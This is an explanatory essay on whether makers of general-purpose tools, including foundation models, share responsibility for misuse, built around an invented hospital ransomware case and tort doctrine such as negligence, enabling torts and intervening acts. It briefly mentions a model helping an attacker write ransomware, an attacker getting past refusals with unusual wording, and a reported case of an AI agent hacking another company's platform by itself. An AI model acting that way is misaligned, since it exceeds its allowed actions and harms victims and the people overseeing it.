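# How far responsibility for misuse should travel up a chain of general-purpose tools

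## The chain of tools and what responsibility can mean

Responsibility for misuse concerns who should answer for a harm besides the person who deliberately caused it. The question comes up whenever that person used things other people made, such as a chemical, a rented server, published code or an AI model. Most makers never meet the people who use their products, and most uses are harmless. Still, some makers know that a fraction of their customers will do damage, some could prevent it, and some earn money from it. Courts, legislators and philosophers disagree about which of these facts should shift some of the blame or financial liability from the wrongdoer to the maker.

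The question matters in practice because wrongdoers are often out of reach. In November 2026 a suspected ransomware attack, in which intruders lock an organisation's files and demand payment, hit the University Hospital of Guadeloupe. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reports that doctors postponed surgeries, suspended some cancer treatments and went back to pen and paper. Nobody had established who was behind the attack. Investigators were looking into whether the intruders came in through an IT supplier that had reportedly been breached months earlier. A patient who wants compensation after such an attack will look for someone who can be found.

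### One attack and four suppliers

A simplified, invented case makes it easier to compare the makers' positions. An attacker writes a program that scrambles a hospital's files, then demands money for the key. The attacker writes the program with help from a foundation model, an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. A free compiler translates the code into instructions a machine can run. The scrambling is done by a standard cryptography library, which is ready-made code that other programs use to keep data secret. The attacker sends the program to the hospital from an internet-connected computer rented from a hosting company. The hospital loses access to its records for nine days. Surgeons have to postpone one patient's operation, and the patient suffers a permanent injury. The police never find the attacker.

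| Supplier | What it supplied | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who publish the compiler | Translation of the attacker's code | That some users write harmful programs; nothing about this user | Almost nothing: the compiler runs on the user's own computer |
| Maintainers of the cryptography library | The lock on the files | That extortionists use strong encryption, as banks and hospitals do; nothing about this user | Very little: a weaker lock would be weaker for everyone, the hospital included |
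| Hosting company | The server and its connection | The customer's account details; a complaint about the account had also lain unopened in its inbox for three days | Read the complaint and close the account |
| Developer of the foundation model | Help with writing parts of the program | That some people ask for such help; these requests passed through its computers, though no employee read them | Train the model to refuse, screen requests, close the account |

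The model's place in the chain is realistic. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers combined human and AI work against a group of British schools and took financial data. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) gives a much broader count, but "linked" is vague, and such a figure shows little about how much the AI added to any one attack.

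Upstream means nearer to the origin of a tool, and downstream means nearer to the person who finally uses it. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, define an upstream organisation as one whose inputs materially enable what another organisation does, and they point out that the result looks more like a network than a line. "Chain" is a convenient simplification in the hospital case too, because the hosting company runs software that somebody built with a compiler, and the model's developer may itself rent computers from a host.

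Parties at different points in the chain also know different things. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that an AI developer knows its model's limitations but not how people will use it, while users know their own purposes but may not know the limitations. Deployers, the firms that put a model to work in a product, sit between them and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has complete knowledge, and that placing every obligation on one of them makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Their subject is AI that causes harm nobody intended, which differs importantly from the hospital case, where the attacker knows exactly what the pieces are for.

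### Five meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart began his account of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain that uses the word in several senses. *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four he separated: the duties of a role, causation, liability, and the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt his scheme in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, taking capacity for granted and separating moral responsibility from legal liability. For misuse, it helps to split legal liability again, since different rules govern compensation and criminal guilt. Calling a toolmaker responsible could then mean five things: that it causally contributed to the harm, is blameworthy, owes compensation, is criminally guilty, or has a duty to prevent or repair the harm. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are neither legal persons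 nor moral agents, so the candidates for responsibility are people and organisations. In the hospital case, the candidates include the developer but not the model.

Causal contribution is the easiest to establish. Porter and colleagues require only that someone be *a* cause, however minor, and they suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. For the attack, that set includes the attacker's decision, the compiler, the library, the server and the hospital's vulnerable machines. Without the compiler, the remaining conditions would not be sufficient, so its makers count as a cause. Under the more familiar "but for" test, a contribution is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The compiler probably fails that test, because the attacker could have downloaded a different one the same afternoon. People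 who argue over whether a toolmaker "caused" a crime are sometimes only using different tests.

Blame requires more than contributing to harm. Philosophers often analyse it in terms of control and knowledge, so that people are to blame for what they could have avoided and either knew about or should have known about. The compiler's volunteers contributed to the attack, but they aren't culpable, because they knew nothing of this attacker and could not have stopped an individual user. The hosting company is more open to blame because it had received the complaint and left it unread. Carelessness can also occur without causation. If the attacker had moved to another company's server before the complaint arrived, leaving it unread would have been just as careless but would have contributed nothing to the hospital's loss.

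Someone who did nothing wrong can still owe compensation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement on how existing English law applies to AI, gives an example involving a malfunction rather than misuse. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, an NHS trust (the public body that runs a hospital) could be liable to a patient for a fault in an outside firm's diagnostic tool, even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

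Employers are in a similar position when they pay compensation for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, accepts that someone can be vicariously responsible (answerable for another person's act) without contributing causally. The two disagree less if hiring the employee counts as a causal contribution, as it does under the NESS test.

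A person can be guilty of a crime before anyone is hurt. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention of 2001 requires its member states to make it an offence to produce or sell a program designed primarily for breaking into or sabotaging computers, provided the seller intends that use. Its explanatory report describes this as a way to act "at the source", before an attack. If the hospital's attacker had bought the finished program from a specialist instead of writing it, the specialist would have been guilty at the moment of sale, even if the attacker never ran it. None of the four suppliers in the worked case would be guilty of this offence, because none intended an attack.

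A duty to prevent or repair harm concerns what someone should do next. The hosting company may deserve no reproach for taking on the attacker as a customer, but once somebody there reads the complaint, it plausibly has a duty to act. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort the possible responses into halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and mitigating it in advance. Suppliers differ in which of these they can do. The host can halt the attack by cutting off the server, and the model's developer can make the next attack harder to write, but neither can restore the hospital's files. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clearly stated, suited to its context, practically achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. The compiler's volunteers could not practically check what every user is building,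 so a duty to do so would fail this test.

### The legal vocabulary

A tort is a wrongful act or omission for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Tort law compensates the injured, discourages harmful conduct and sometimes punishes it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). US tort law is mostly state law, developed by judges case by case, so the details vary. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and its outline is much the same in the United States as in England. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that they suffered an injury of a kind courts recognise, and that the breach caused the injury.

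Suppose the injured patient sues the hosting company. Duty is the hardest element to establish, because the company has a contract with the attacker but no dealings with the patient. A court would have to decide that people who rent out servers owe a duty of care to strangers. The injury is plain, and breach is easier to argue than duty, especially if other hosts read their complaints within hours.

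The patient must then prove two kinds of causation. The first is that the attack would not have happened but for the company's failure, which is harder to show if the attacker had a second server ready. The second is proximate cause, meaning that the breach and the injury are connected closely enough for liability. Defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably anticipate, and here another person's crime came between the company's breach and the patient's injury.

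If the hospital sued, it would face an extra obstacle because American courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue. It may therefore have a weaker claim than its patient, even though it lost the most money.

Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. In its best-known form, product liability, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. One justification, unrelated to blame, is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss better than an individual can. Product liability fits the compiler poorly, because the volunteers who made it sold nothing. All four suppliers can also reply that their tools worked properly. A patient would have to argue that a missing safeguard is itself a defect, which is more likely to succeed against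 the model's developer than against the library's maintainers. A patient in England would face another obstacle because, according to A&O Shearman, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only where it forms part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has announced a review of how the Act treats pure software.

Secondary liability makes someone liable for another person's wrong, for example because they aided or induced it. A negligence claim against the host rests on the host's own carelessness, whereas a secondary claim depends on whether the host joined in the attacker's wrong. In a recent American copyright case, music companies sued the internet provider Cox over its subscribers' illegal file sharing. A monitoring firm had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications,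 Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled nine to nothing for Cox in March 2026, on the ground that Cox had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Two justices agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning. The ruling would not be binding in a dispute over a hospital, but it shows that knowing about misuse may not be enough for secondary liability.

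Criminal law has its own rules on helping or encouraging an offence. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than civil plaintiffs, and they usually have to prove the accused's state of mind. Every offence in the Cybercrime Convention requires intention. A careless host might therefore owe damages without being guilty of a crime.

### General-purpose, dual-use and misuse

A general-purpose tool is a product or service that has many unrelated uses, most of them lawful, and whose maker leaves the choice among them to the user. Hospital scheduling software is not general-purpose because it has only one use, even if it has thousands of customers. Neither is a kit for breaking into stolen phones, which might have several uses but few lawful ones. Software written to order also falls outside the definition, because the programmer agreed to its purpose in advance.

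None of these points has a natural cut-off, as the Cybercrime Convention's drafters discovered. The Council of Europe's report says they debated at length whether to cover only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime. They rejected this as too narrow, because prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a device met the test. They also refused to cover all devices, since only the seller's intent would then separate a crime from ordinary trade. They settled on devices designed or adapted "primarily" for an offence, which makes the test a matter of degree. They also exempted tools made for authorised security testing, some of which do the same things as an intruder's tools.

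The American copyright cases use a different test. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, a service is "tailored to infringement" when it is not capable of substantial lawful use. This test depends on what a tool can do, while the Convention's depends on what somebody designed it to do, and neither depends on what people actually do with it. Suppose a password-testing program was written for security staff and any company could use it lawfully, but criminals account for nine in ten of its uses. It would pass both tests despite being used mostly for crime. A hosting company can also have the same servers as its competitors but run a different business, attracting extortionists because it is known to ignore complaints.

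Generality also changes along the chain. A foundation model has many uses, but a deployer can build it into a tool that only reads medical scans. According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce thinks the developer of such a narrow tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot and harmful. The taskforce thinks a foundation model's developer is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable uses. On misuse, it thinks that the more general-purpose the system is, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be before its developer was liable. It expects such cases to be rare, though "not impossible". In the hospital case, the attacker did the narrowing by combining general tools into a program with one purpose.

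Something is dual-use if it has both legitimate and seriously harmful uses, which is different from being general-purpose. A chemical with one industrial use and one use in weapons is dual-use but not general-purpose. A spreadsheet is general-purpose but hardly dual-use, while the cryptography library is both.

Misuse is a deliberate harmful or unlawful use of a tool by someone other than its maker, so accidents and defects don't count. This definition is somewhat harder to apply to AI systems that act on their own. Reed and colleagues distinguish choosing a goal, which they reserve for the human user, from choosing the means, which the user can leave to the system. If the attacker tells an AI agent to extort the hospital and the agent works out how, that is still misuse, because the harmful goal was the attacker's. But if the user's goal was innocent and the system did harm in pursuing it,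 there is no misuser for the maker to blame. Reed and colleagues cite press coverage from July 2026 of such a case, in which an OpenAI agent hacked another company's platform by itself.

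## Whether the misuser's free choice clears the toolmaker

The simplest defence for all four suppliers in the hospital case is that somebody else decided to commit the crime. In arguments about firearms, the slogan "people kill people" expresses the same thought, treating the gun as a neutral instrument. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, recalls that the sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both this slogan and its rival, "guns kill people", because neither the person nor the gun acts alone. Even if Latour was right, that doesn't settle who should answer for a shooting. Lawyers and philosophers have a more careful argument than the slogan for holding only the shooter responsible.

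### The argument for stopping at the last person

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The misuser freely chose to do harm.
2. A free choice to do harm is a new cause of whatever follows from it.
3. People who acted before a new cause do not answer for what follows from it.
4. Therefore the toolmaker does not answer for the misuse.

Hart and his fellow legal scholar Tony Honoré gave the best-known legal version in *Causation in the Law* (1959). *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, quotes their formula. A second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, if the second means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting in concert. Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest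 court, endorsed the idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, where the defendant had supplied a drug that another man injected into himself. The injection was the man's own voluntary and informed decision, so the supplier had not caused it.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth proposed a moral version, the principle of the intervening action, in 1981. In his example, terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death (*Gewirth on Absolute Rights*, Pomona College, 2022). Abrams refuses, the terrorists carry out the threat, and thousands die. Gewirth holds that Abrams has no moral responsibility for those deaths, because the terrorists knew the circumstances and intended the result, and their act was both the more direct cause and the sufficient condition of the deaths. The principle covers recklessness as well as intention. It also covers earlier inaction as well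 as earlier action, so it would excuse the hosting company for the unread complaint as readily as it would excuse the compiler's volunteers.

The argument is attractive because it holds adults responsible for what they do and sets a clear limit on toolmakers' responsibility. If the volunteers are responsible for the attack, it is hard to see why the maker of the attacker's keyboard is not. But Hart and Honoré exclude people acting in concert, so a supplier who joins the plan is an accomplice and cannot rely on the argument.

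### Testing the premises

The attacker in the hospital case plainly chose freely, since nobody deceived or threatened them. Other choices are harder to classify. In *Kennedy*, the court treated an addict's injection as a free act, but philosophers often use an addict taking a drug as the standard example of an unfree act.

Anger raises the same difficulty. Suppose a man shouts during a quarrel that he will kill his neighbour, and a bystander hands him a knife. One might say that rage made the killing less than free, so the bystander still shares the blame. Now suppose the man is calm and has thought it over for a week when he asks for the knife. His choice is freer, so if free choices relieved earlier actors, the bystander would be less to blame, which is hard to believe. The bystander knew what the knife was for in both cases. The shop that sold the knife a year earlier didn't know, and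 its ignorance excuses it equally whether the killer was furious or calm. The supplier's state of mind seems to matter more here than the killer's.

The claim that a free choice is a new cause is a rule for assigning responsibility, not a factual discovery. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended it in 1989, offered it as one and accepted that people can and do study human behaviour as the effect of other causes. A rule like this can't independently support the conclusion that earlier people aren't responsible for the misuse, because that is already what calling the choice a "new cause" means.

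The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought one person could cause another's voluntary act. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he treated this as a matter of degree. In his view, the more a person's reaction could be expected, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. The strength of the first person's push also matters, because if a slight stimulus was enough, the second person's own character mostly explains the act. By that standard the compiler's volunteers have a strong defense, since a free download does very little to turn anyone into an extortionist, but someone who spent months goading the attacker would not.

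English courts have not applied the "free, deliberate, and informed" formula consistently either. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who was left in constant pain and later obtained euthanasia in Belgium. Doctors had confirmed that his request was voluntary and well considered. The Court of Appeal still held that his choice did not automatically rule out a murder conviction, and that the jury should consider whether his suicide was reasonably foreseeable. The jury did not convict her of murder. The case is of limited help to someone suing a toolmaker, because the woman had committed a terrible wrong before the man made his choice.

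Gewirth clears Abrams because the terrorists' act was sufficient for the deaths, but it was sufficient only because the bomb was already in place. Likewise, the attacker's command locked the hospital's files only because the library and the server were there to carry it out. A defender can reply that the last act completes the set of conditions needed for the harm, but this shows only that the act came last. It is not obvious why that should excuse an earlier person who also knew what would happen.

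The principle also gives strange results in other cases. In *Gewirth's absolutism*, Green (2007) imagines that the terrorists demand something much less important and Abrams still refuses. The principle would clear him of the city's destruction just as completely. Green also considers the case where Abrams gives in and tortures his mother. Taken literally, the principle would then clear the terrorists of killing her, because Abrams's own knowing act comes between their threat and her death. Green thinks the principle fails both tests. One could restrict it to cases where obeying would violate somebody's rights, but according to Pomona College's teaching notes, that restriction would need its own justification. It would also do little for toolmakers, who can usually withhold a tool without violating anyone's rights.

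*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) attacks the third premise most directly, by comparing two killings. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved. Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells him the truth, thinking it 80% likely that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely decides to do it. In the second, Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of killing him. In both cases Stringer directly controls only his own movements, whether he is speaking or pulling a trigger, and he intends the death, foresees it and brings it about as planned. Because the odds are the same, a difference in blame can't be explained by people being less predictable than guns. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame in both cases.

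Omar is also fully to blame. Blomberg uses "fully" to mean without excuse and in proportion to the harm a person intended and foresaw, so two people can each be fully to blame for one death. Blaming either Stringer or Omar doesn't reduce the other's guilt. Compensation works differently because the patient's loss is a fixed sum, so whatever one defendant pays reduces what the others owe. People who object that suing a supplier "lets the criminal off" mistakenly assume that blame is divided in the same way.

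Blomberg's argument refutes the claim that nobody is ever responsible for what another person freely does. It does not show that toolmakers usually are, because Stringer intended the killing and none of the four suppliers intended the attack. Blomberg mentions only in passing that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is plausibly to blame for it to a lesser degree. Most of the dispute about suppliers concerns this lesser blame.

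### Doing, enabling and failing to prevent

The attacker did the harm by locking the files. The compiler's volunteers enabled it by supplying a tool the attacker used. A passer-by who saw the attack on a café screen and walked on would only have failed to prevent it. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the person had never been there. Without the volunteers, the attacker would have had one tool fewer, whereas nothing would have changed without the passer-by. The hosting company both enabled the attack, by renting out the server, and failed to prevent it, by leaving the complaint unread.

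These categories matter in law because courts generally recognise no duty to stop one person from harming another. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on that rule in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a case that *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) discusses at length. A guest left a bring-your-own-beer party at probably three times the legal alcohol limit and drove into another car, killing one person and badly injuring three. One of the injured, Zoe Childs, sued the hosts, arguing that they had facilitated the drinking. The court answered that the drunk driving was the guest's act, so her complaint was really that the hosts had failed to stop him. It held that they had no duty to do so, because an adult guest "does not park his autonomy at the door".

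The law makes exceptions for those with a special role. Prisons must take care not to release violent inmates wrongly, and railways must protect their passengers. A toolmaker usually has no such relationship with either the misuser or the victim. Whether it owes a duty of care therefore depends largely on whether a court describes supplying a tool as creating a risk, which normally brings such a duty, or as failing to control somebody else.

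### How tort law changed its question

Older tort law often treated the last wrongdoer as the only cause of an injury. Suppose a train driver carelessly fails to sound the horn at a crossing, and a careless motorist then pushes a stationary car onto the track. As Goldberg and Zipursky describe the older approach, the motorist's carelessness would relieve the railway of liability, even if the horn would have saved the person in the stationary car. The case for relieving the earlier wrongdoer was even clearer when the later one committed a deliberate crime.

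The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, by contrast, provides in Section 19 that conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, so a court applying it would ask whether the crime was one of those risks. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatements as summaries of American law, which courts may follow but need not.

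In the hospital case, leaving a complaint about a customer unread is careless largely because the customer may be attacking someone. The attack is the risk that made the host's conduct careless, so the attacker's free choice does not excuse the host. Suppose instead that the compiler's volunteers had carelessly released a version that corrupted users' documents, and the attacker happened to use that version. The release would be careless because of the danger to documents. Extortion is a different risk, so section 34 would not make the volunteers liable for it. The test does not settle how precisely a supplier must foresee the crime.

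Robert Rabin's 1999 essay *Enabling Torts* gave this kind of liability its name. One of its leading examples was the 1989 case *Vince v. Wilson*. A great-aunt paid for her grandnephew's car although she knew he abused drugs or alcohol, had no licence and had failed several driving tests. He crashed and injured his passenger. The Vermont Supreme Court let the passenger's claims go forward against both the great-aunt and the car dealer.

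*Vince* extended an older doctrine called negligent entrustment. Someone who controls a dangerous object, nearly always a car or a gun, must not let anyone they know to be unfit use it. Some states also count what the owner should have known. The standard case is a man who gives his car keys to a drunk friend. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that the doctrine rests on the owner's continuing right to say who may use the object. Most states that have considered the question have therefore held that an outright sale or gift is not an entrustment, whatever the seller knew about the buyer. Courts have also rejected claims against banks that lent bad drivers the money for a car. On this reasoning, the compiler's volunteers resemble sellers, because they keep no control over a downloaded copy. The hosting company looks more like the car's owner, since it still owns the server and can cut off the customer,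 but a court would have to stretch a doctrine built around cars and guns to cover it.

Scholars disagree about how far the law has moved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a modern trend in which a third party's misuse defeats a claim only when the defendant could not have foreseen it. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the Restatement recommends a change that courts have mostly refused to make. They think courts hold earlier actors liable on narrower grounds, such as joining in the wrong or breaking a special duty to protect the victim.

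Goldberg and Zipursky disagree with Rabin about *Hines v. Garrett*, a 1921 Virginia case in which a railway put a passenger off at an unsafe place and strangers raped her as she walked to the station. Rabin read the ruling against the railway as an early example of enabling liability. Goldberg and Zipursky point to the next sentence of the judgment, which bases liability on a carrier's duty to its passengers. If they are right, the case does little to support a claim by the hospital's patient against the hosting company, because the patient was never its customer.

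They also worry about where a general rule would lead. Suppose a woman knows that her violently jealous former boyfriend sometimes visits the only bar in a small town. She meets a date there, and the former boyfriend attacks him. The attack was foreseeable and she helped create the opportunity for it, so on their reading of the Restatement she could be liable. A defender of the rule can answer that meeting someone for a drink is not careless. That is surely right, but American courts normally leave carelessness to the jury, and she would want the case dismissed before it got that far.

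### Why courts still protect ordinary sales

Judges can dismiss such a case early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty of care. A no-duty ruling usually covers a whole category of conduct, so it also protects later defendants.

The Restatement itself allows for these rulings. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes its commentary on section 19, which discusses shops that sell cars and firearms. Sellers can foresee that some buyers will drive irresponsibly or use guns for improper purposes. Even so, the commentary calls it "troublesome" to start sending juries claims that a shop should have screened its customers better. Judges should first consider the consequences for the whole trade. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences.

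One reason is the cost of litigation. Ramakrishnan notes that a careful business may still pay because a court makes a mistake or because settling is cheaper than a trial. If a tool has millions of buyers, even a small chance of being sued over each buyer could make the seller withdraw it or refuse harmless customers. Some courts also appeal to the user's own responsibility. When a crash victim sued a mobile-phone company on the ground that phones foreseeably distract drivers, an Indiana court said that the driver was responsible for driving carefully.

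Gun cases show how much protection these rulings can give. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court rejected a claim that manufacturers had marketed handguns negligently. It held that a defendant generally has no duty to control third parties, even where it could in practice. Congress went further in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which stopped most such claims from developing further in the courts. The older idea that a crime breaks the chain of causation has thus partly survived as a rule about duty.

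If a free choice always relieved earlier actors, the defence would cover every supplier who was not an accomplice, whereas a policy of protecting ordinary commerce depends on facts about the trade, including how useful the product is and what it would cost to check buyers. Those facts differ between someone who gives away a compiler and a company that can suspend an account within minutes. The absence of a legal duty also does not settle the moral question. A dealer who sells a car to a visibly drunk customer and watches him drive away is about as blameworthy as someone who lends him a car, though in most states an entrustment claim against the dealer would fail. The dealer may still be liable on another ground if the sale is a pretence. A Colorado appeal court held in 1992 that a dealer who used sham sales to supply cars to a driver it knew to be very dangerous could be jointly liable for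 the injuries the driver caused.

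## How specific a foreseen misuse must be

Any car dealer can expect some customers to drive dangerously, but the Colorado dealer that arranged the sham sales could expect it of one particular customer. A rule that treated these cases alike would either hold every dealer responsible for its customers' crashes or excuse the Colorado dealer despite what it knew about that customer.

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the maker's place would have expected harm of that kind, so a maker who foresaw nothing can still be at fault. The test is difficult to apply because people can define "harm of that kind" broadly or narrowly.

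### Three descriptions of one attack

Before the attack on the hospital, a supplier might have predicted any of the following:

1. Someone will commit a crime with this tool.
2. Someone will use it for this kind of crime: locking an organisation's files and demanding money.
3. This customer will use it to attack this hospital.

The first prediction is true of almost anything that sells in large numbers, including kitchen knives and telephones. The compiler's volunteers could predict little more than that. The cryptography library's maintainers and the foundation model's developer could make the second prediction, since both know that extortionists use tools like theirs. The attacker's requests to the model would have supported a more specific prediction, but no employee had read them.

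Only the hosting company could easily have come close to the third. The complaint in its inbox identified the customer, though not the next victim. Nobody at the company foresaw the attack, because nobody had opened the complaint, but a reasonable host would have opened it.

Being able to predict a crime more precisely doesn't always make a supplier more responsible for it. The library's maintainers can say more about the likely crime than the compiler's volunteers can, but they are not much better able to prevent it.

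Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects each side in court to choose the description that helps it, with people injured by AI describing the risk in general terms and developers pointing to the particular chain of events. Either approach becomes absurd at the extreme, because nobody could have foreseen a nine-day loss of records that delayed this patient's operation, and anybody could have foreseen "harm to someone". Lawyers have had the same argument over fertiliser used in bombs and cold medicine used to make illegal drugs.

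### Unknown buyers and statistical victims

A maker with many users can be almost certain that at least one of them will misuse its tool. Suppose a tool has a million users, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of committing a serious crime with it. The maker should expect about ten crimes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or more than 99.99%. The maker therefore seems to know that it is supplying a criminal with as much certainty as a shopkeeper who recognises a customer as one.

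But this certainty comes from the size of the business. A maker with 1,000 users of the same sort has only about a 1% chance of supplying even one criminal. If the supply were wrong because of this near-certainty, the large maker could avoid the wrong by splitting into a thousand small firms, even though the same ten crimes would follow.

American law normally treats people as intending a harm if they are substantially certain that their act will cause it. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would limit that rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one area. Under that limit, a knife manufacturer that knows some users will cut themselves does not intend the cuts.

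Still, not knowing who will suffer is not an excuse in itself. A pharmacist who learns that one bottle in a batch of a thousand contains poison, and sells the whole batch anyway, is about as blameworthy as one who hands the poisoned bottle to a customer he knows. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will give generously to save one particular child while neglecting deaths that appear only in statistics. Knowing who the victim is makes a death more vivid, but it's hard to see why it should make the death worse.

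The pharmacist can prevent harm with less sacrifice than the toolmaker can. He can throw away a thousand bottles, but the toolmaker can't pick out the ten criminals, so it would have to turn away a million people. Knowing which customer is dangerous matters morally largely because it lets a seller prevent harm with little sacrifice. Partial knowledge can have the same effect. If a host finds that most attacks come from accounts opened with stolen card details, it can refuse all such accounts without knowing which of them belong to attackers.

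Philosophers disagree about how to weigh harm that nobody can easily prevent. Contractualists judge a policy by the objections that each affected person could reasonably raise, and some contractualists consider those objections before anyone knows who will be hurt. On this view, a hospital patient has little to complain about when volunteers publish a cryptography library, because encryption protects the patient's records every day and adds only a tiny risk of injury. Critics reply that someone will almost certainly be hurt, and that not knowing who it will be doesn't weaken that person's complaint. The critics could still approve of publishing the library, but they would have to show that its benefits justify a serious injury to someone.

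### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence claim, and they need a different amount of detail at each.

The judge first decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court ruled that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. A dissenting judge thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that courts should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause.

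According to Abungu, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but most other state courts do. A 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi found that most courts looked at the plaintiff's particular injury or risk, while a handful asked only whether the defendant had created a general type of danger.

A specific warning can help create a duty that would not otherwise exist. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later did. California's highest court held that therapists in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane reads the case as extending the role of foreseeability from causation to duty. But the court also relied on the therapist's special relationship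 with the patient, and toolmakers usually have no such relationship with their users.

The jury normally decides breach by weighing how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was against the precautions available. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi in which two equally drunk friends drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they took the same risk. Likewise, the hosting company was careless to leave the complaint unread, regardless of whether its customer went on to attack a hospital or a furniture shop.

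The jury also usually decides proximate cause, by asking whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant should have foreseen. Attacks on hospitals are common knowledge, and doctors have had to postpone surgery because of them, as they did in Guadeloupe, so the hosting company would have a weak argument that only lost data and money were foreseeable, not permanent physical injuries.

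### Whether a model's breadth makes misuse unforeseeable

Ramakrishnan argues that the makers of foundation models have a harder time foreseeing misuse than the makers of narrow ones. The developer of a model that only reads medical scans can work through the ways someone might misuse or alter it, but the possible misuses of a general model are too varied for that. That variety also makes the risk hard to insure. Partly for this reason, courts have refused to impose strict liability on firms whose sound components another manufacturer puts into a defective product.

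In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner can break into a digital wallet and steal the money in it. The developer could foresee that some of the people it taught would be thieves. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for making the lessons available.

Ramakrishnan uses this as an argument against strict liability for every misuse, and it is a good one, but it does not show that developers can't foresee the best-known misuses. Ramakrishnan notes that developers have publicly pledged to reduce the risk of severe misuse, and a company that has promised to guard against cyberattacks can hardly call one unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan also rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but leaves open how far their liability should go.

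Where courts make foreseeability part of the duty of care, Abungu wants them to consider only broad categories of harm. If an autonomous AI agent injured someone, it would be enough that the injury came from misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Developers may object that they cannot predict what an agent will do because its inner workings are opaque. Abungu answers that they chose this opacity by preferring complex, more accurate designs to simpler ones that people can follow, and that they should not escape liability because of that choice. But the simpler designs cannot do what a foundation model does, so the developers' real choice was whether to build such a model at all.

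Abungu writes only about personal injury caused by agents that act with little or no human oversight. The argument from opacity applies less well to misuse. When the attacker asks for help with a file-scrambling program and gets it, the model may be working as its designers expected. They could not predict the attacker's decision, but that has nothing to do with how they built the model. Opacity matters more if the attacker got past the model's refusals with unusual wording, because the developer's uncertainty about which requests will succeed comes partly from its design choices.

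Abungu's argument about timing applies unchanged to misuse. Some judges would require the patient to show, before trial, that the developer could have foreseen the attacker's exact method. That requirement would lead them to dismiss nearly every such claim before anyone examined the developer's precautions.

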